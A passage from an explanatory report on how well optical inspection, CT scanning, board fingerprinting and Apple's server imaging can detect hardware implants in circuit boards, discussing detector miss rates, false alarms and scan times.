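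| Method | Missing parts overlooked | Visible parts overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 90% | 51% |
| YOLOv11 | 87% | 57% |
| RT-DETR | 92% | 58% |
| D-FINE | 93% | 67% |
| Two-stage system | 75% | Not tested |
| Four anomaly detectors | 100% | Not tested |

The first four methods in the table are general object detectors that the researchers retrained on circuit boards. The two-stage system uses one program to suggest many possible locations and another to check each one. It found more missing parts, but judging by the published scores, roughly nine in ten of its alarms were false.

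Running the detectors on smaller, enlarged pieces of the images did not help much, so resolution was probably not the main problem. The detectors usually missed the empty footprint entirely. In the detailed results for YOLOv11, 68% of missing chips and every missing LED went undetected.

The four anomaly detectors learned from images of complete boards and then looked for anything abnormal. They found none of the missing parts because they had no aligned reference for the particular board. This shows how much the detectors depend on having a reference, not that comparison with a golden reference fails.

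The test is only indirect evidence of whether inspection would catch an implant. The researchers call the parts missing, but designers leave many footprints empty on purpose, so some of these boards were probably complete. An inspector looking for an implant must instead decide whether a filled footprint should be empty. That is probably harder without a reference, because a filled footprint looks normal.

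On unfamiliar designs, even the best detector missed about half of the visible parts. A buyer who used such a program to list every part before checking for suspicious ones would start with a very incomplete list. Similarly, *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* says that human inspectors' interpretation becomes subjective and error-prone without a trusted baseline.

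### Why clean boards raise alarms

Even with a good reference, software finds many harmless differences, such as parts from a second supplier. Weiss describes a passive component that the factory's records listed as a Panasonic part because a supplier had mislabelled it. Its shape and finish identified it as a Vishay part. The system was right to flag it, but an inspector looking for implants would have counted it as a false alarm.

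Board revisions and rework also trigger alarms, and Weiss acknowledges that a person still has to determine whether a difference comes from fraud, error or rework. The system flagged a loose label stuck to a board, which was worth removing because it could have covered something.

Ordinary solder joints also vary in appearance, because their shiny, curved surfaces reflect light differently after small changes in shape or angle. Parts settle in slightly different positions as the solder melts. *Towards Pixel-Wise Anomaly Location for High-Resolution PCBA via Self-Supervised Image Reconstruction* (2025) gives strong reflections and normal changes in position as reasons why template comparison produces so many false positives on assembled boards.

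Using more reference boards reduces these alarms. Suppose that 5% of boards have a capacitor from a second supplier. A random set of 20 reference boards has a 36% chance of including none of them, in which case the software may flag the capacitor as suspicious. With 100 reference boards, the chance falls to 0.6%. But if 5% of boards have a seeded implant instead, the 100 reference boards will almost certainly include at least one of them, and the software may learn to accept the implant. Someone therefore has to check the reference boards against the design files before using them.

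The uncertainty in Weiss's figures matters a great deal on large boards. If a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the upper limit in the paper, applies to each part, a clean board with 3,000 parts produces 15 false alarms on average, and a delivery of 1,000 such boards produces about 15,000. Checking them at a minute each would take 250 hours.

If the rate applies to each board, the same delivery would produce only about five false alarms. With one altered board in the delivery and a 99% chance of detecting it, roughly one in six flagged boards would have an implant. A manufacturer could easily investigate six boards, even if it had to take them apart.

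The software could still be useful at the higher rate, because it reduces the number of parts to check on each board from 3,000 to about 15. An inspector can shorten the list further by starting with parts on the wires most useful to an attacker. If 30 parts on each board connect to the management controller's flash bus and debug ports, they would produce about 150 false alarms in 1,000 boards, which would take two and a half hours to check. This would leave any implants elsewhere on the boards for a later check.

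### Sandia's CT comparisons

The US government's Sandia National Laboratories has compared CT scans of boards with a known-good copy. In the slides *How to "Photocopy" a Printed Circuit Board*, Sorte (2021) explains that boards are harder to scan than people because a body is a "bag of water with some bones", while a board has a lot of metal, several materials and important features as small as 50 micrometres on many layers. Sandia's process separates the scan into layers, turns each into a black-and-white pattern and reconstructs the design files from them.

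*Printed Wiring Assemblies (PWA) and Counterfeit Detection using Non-Destructive X-ray CT Analysis* (Walker, 2022) describes a comparison on a 16-layer board about the size of a large server board, measuring 11 by 16 inches (279 by 406 mm) and about 2 mm thick. Sandia's Turquoise and Laserbeak software lets an analyst compare each layer with a scan of a good board or with the original design files.

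Walker concentrated on the area around one large chip, where many vias pass through the board. The manufacturing standard called for a copper ring at least 25 micrometres wide around each via on the inner layers. Measuring the rings required a resolution of 12 to 16 micrometres. Some rings were narrower than the standard allowed, and the copper pattern was shifted by about 25 to 75 micrometres and rotated by an estimated half a degree or more. The analysts aligned the scan with the design files by hand, which may account for some of the rotation.

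Walker attributed the signs to poor workmanship, not tampering, though according to the slides they could easily suggest a counterfeit. This is good evidence that CT can find very small differences inside a large board. It is not a test of implant detection, because nobody had hidden an implant in the board, and the slides include no detection or false-alarm rates.

Boards with parts on them were harder to image because dense components left false shadows in the scans. In 2022 Sandia was still researching ways to remove these shadows automatically. One idea was to identify the dense parts in the original projections and reconstruct them separately.

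More recent research has automated some of the analysis. *Automated 3D semantic segmentation of PCB X-ray CT images and netlist extraction* (Phoulady, Suleiman and colleagues, 2025) describes software that labels the structures in a scan and extracts the netlist, a list of which contacts connect to each other. An inspector could compare this with the design's netlist and treat an extra connection as suspicious, even if the implant's silicon were too faint to recognise.

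### Board size, resolution and scan time

A CT scanner gets its fine resolution by placing the board close to the X-ray source, so a large board may not have room to turn. If the detector is 1 metre from the source and has pixels 0.1 mm wide, cells of 12 micrometres need a magnification of about 8.3, which puts the centre of the board only 12 cm from the source. Half the width of Sandia's board is 14 cm, so the board would hit the source before completing a turn. Walker reports a similar restriction. At the resolution he needed, the board could turn only about 275 degrees, so the software had to reconstruct the image from a partial scan.

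A close-up scan also covers only a small area. If the detector has N pixels in each direction and each cell is w wide, one scan covers a square of about Nw by Nw. A common rule is to take about πN/2 projections per scan. For a board of area A and a time t per projection, the total is

time ≈ A/(Nw)² × πN/2 × t.

For a board the size of Sandia's, a detector 2,000 pixels across and one second per projection, this gives:

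| Cell width | Number of scans | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 micrometres | 3 | 2.5 hours |
| 50 micrometres | 11 | 10 hours |
| 20 micrometres | 71 | 62 hours |
| 12 micrometres | 197 | 7 days |

Halving the cell width quadruples the scan time. The real difference is usually greater, because finer scans also need longer exposures. The table also leaves out the time to move the board and any overlap between scans.

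At the finest resolutions, scanning even one small part can take hours. Rigaku's *Printed Circuit Boards*, a scanner maker's guide, describes a six-hour scan, using 4-micrometre cells, of a single LED package. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026) compares scans of an Nvidia P100 processor package at 1.28 and 0.7 micrometres and finds that the difference significantly affects the visible detail. By the formula above, the sharper scan would take more than three times as long to cover the same area.

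It therefore makes sense to scan a whole board coarsely and only a few places finely. Under the same assumptions, a single scan with 12-micrometre cells covers a square 24 mm across in less than an hour. That may be enough to cover the area between a management controller and its flash chip, where several of the proposed implants would go.

A scanner's advertised resolution doesn't guarantee that it can find a particular flaw. Laboratories test what a scanner can find with phantoms, objects that contain features of known size. *Literature Review of Fabricated Artifacts for X-ray Computed Tomography* (Wu and Kim, 2026) divides phantoms into those that measure resolution, such as fine gratings, and those that test whether a scan reveals defects. A server board with hidden chips of known size would be a useful phantom for implant searches.

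### Recognising an individual board

The small flaws that cause false alarms can also help identify a board. In *TREX-F*, Sarkar, Maitra and colleagues (2025) use CT to record tiny irregularities, unique to each unit, in the solder and other materials. Their software turns these into a code, which a buyer can compare with a new scan of the same board.

The researchers tested the method on an Arduino Uno, a Raspberry Pi 4 and an STM32F407G, which are hobby and development boards much smaller and less dense than server boards. The average accuracy was at least 95%, but an error rate of 5% would still mean about 50 mistakes in a delivery of 1,000 boards.

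Fingerprinting uses each unit as its own reference, as the NSA did with the typewriters and other machines it sent to Moscow in 1984. It should work well against someone who swaps the whole board, but an implant leaves most of the original board in place. A fingerprint taken from one corner could still match after an attacker added a chip in another, so an inspector would also have to compare the rest of the image.

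### Apple's imaging before it seals a server

Apple is unusual in saying publicly that it images server components for security. Its Private Cloud Compute service runs AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company inventories each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them during manufacturing, then seals the server and activates a switch that detects tampering.

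When a server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again using data from independent sources, while an outside observer monitors the process. If the server passes, Apple issues a certificate tied to a secret identity inside the server's processor. Customers' devices send data only to servers with a valid certificate.

It is sensible to seal each server right after imaging it, and using several teams makes it harder for one dishonest employee to approve an altered machine.

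The announcement leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the imaging. It doesn't specify whether "high-resolution" means photographs, X-rays or both, how small a part the images show, whether they cover both faces of each board, or what Apple compares the images with. It gives no figures for false alarms or for tests with deliberately altered servers.

It is also unclear whether the data centre checks include new images, which would mean breaking the seal, or what happens after a repair. Apple also has a longer security guide. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to such documents, Apple expanded the guide in July 2026 and made hardware integrity one of eight named principles.

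Apple accepts that small, sophisticated attacks might escape detection, so it does not rely on imaging alone. It also tries to prevent anyone from directing a particular customer's requests to an altered server. An outside relay hides the customer's internet address, and the system that chooses a server has no information identifying the sender. If one server in 1,000 had an implant and requests went to servers at random, each request would have a 0.1% chance of reaching it. Someone who sent 600 requests would have about a 45% chance of sending at least one to that server, but the attacker could not choose whose requests to read.

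### No public test on a real state implant

No published experiment appears to have measured how often inspectors or software find a real implant made by an intelligence agency. The NSA had Soviet specimens after 1984 and may have used them for such tests, but it has not released any results. A detection rate can be measured only if some of the inspected boards are known to contain implants. D'Antoine's careful teardown, for instance, found nothing malicious, but nobody knew beforehand whether an implant was present.

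The German researchers who hid chips under coils and capacitors came closer to testing whether inspection would catch an implant, because they knew where the chips were. Their results show that some hidden chips are very hard to see, but they don't show how often an inspector who didn't know about the chips would notice one.

Mehta and colleagues, retelling Bloomberg's report, write that Amazon's security team prepared X-ray images in which the alleged chips looked like signal couplers. Amazon denies ever finding such chips. If the images exist, nobody has published them. Releasing them would help settle the dispute and give other inspectors something to compare with.

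This lack of tests is a reason to distrust any general claim that imaging catches a certain percentage of implants. It is not evidence that imaging fails, and most of the publicly built devices are large enough to photograph. But a program's ability to recognise a capacitor from the wrong supplier does not establish that it can recognise a chip made to look like the expected part.

Researchers could run a better test without access to a secret device. *An Automated Framework for Board-level Trojan Benchmarking* (2020) describes software that generates many circuit-board designs containing malicious circuits. These are design files, so a laboratory would still have to manufacture the boards before imaging them. It could mix them with clean boards from different suppliers and revisions and give them all to inspectors who did not know how many were altered. If the inspectors found 270 of 300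 altered boards, the detection rate for those alterations would be about 90%, give or take 3 or 4 percentage points.
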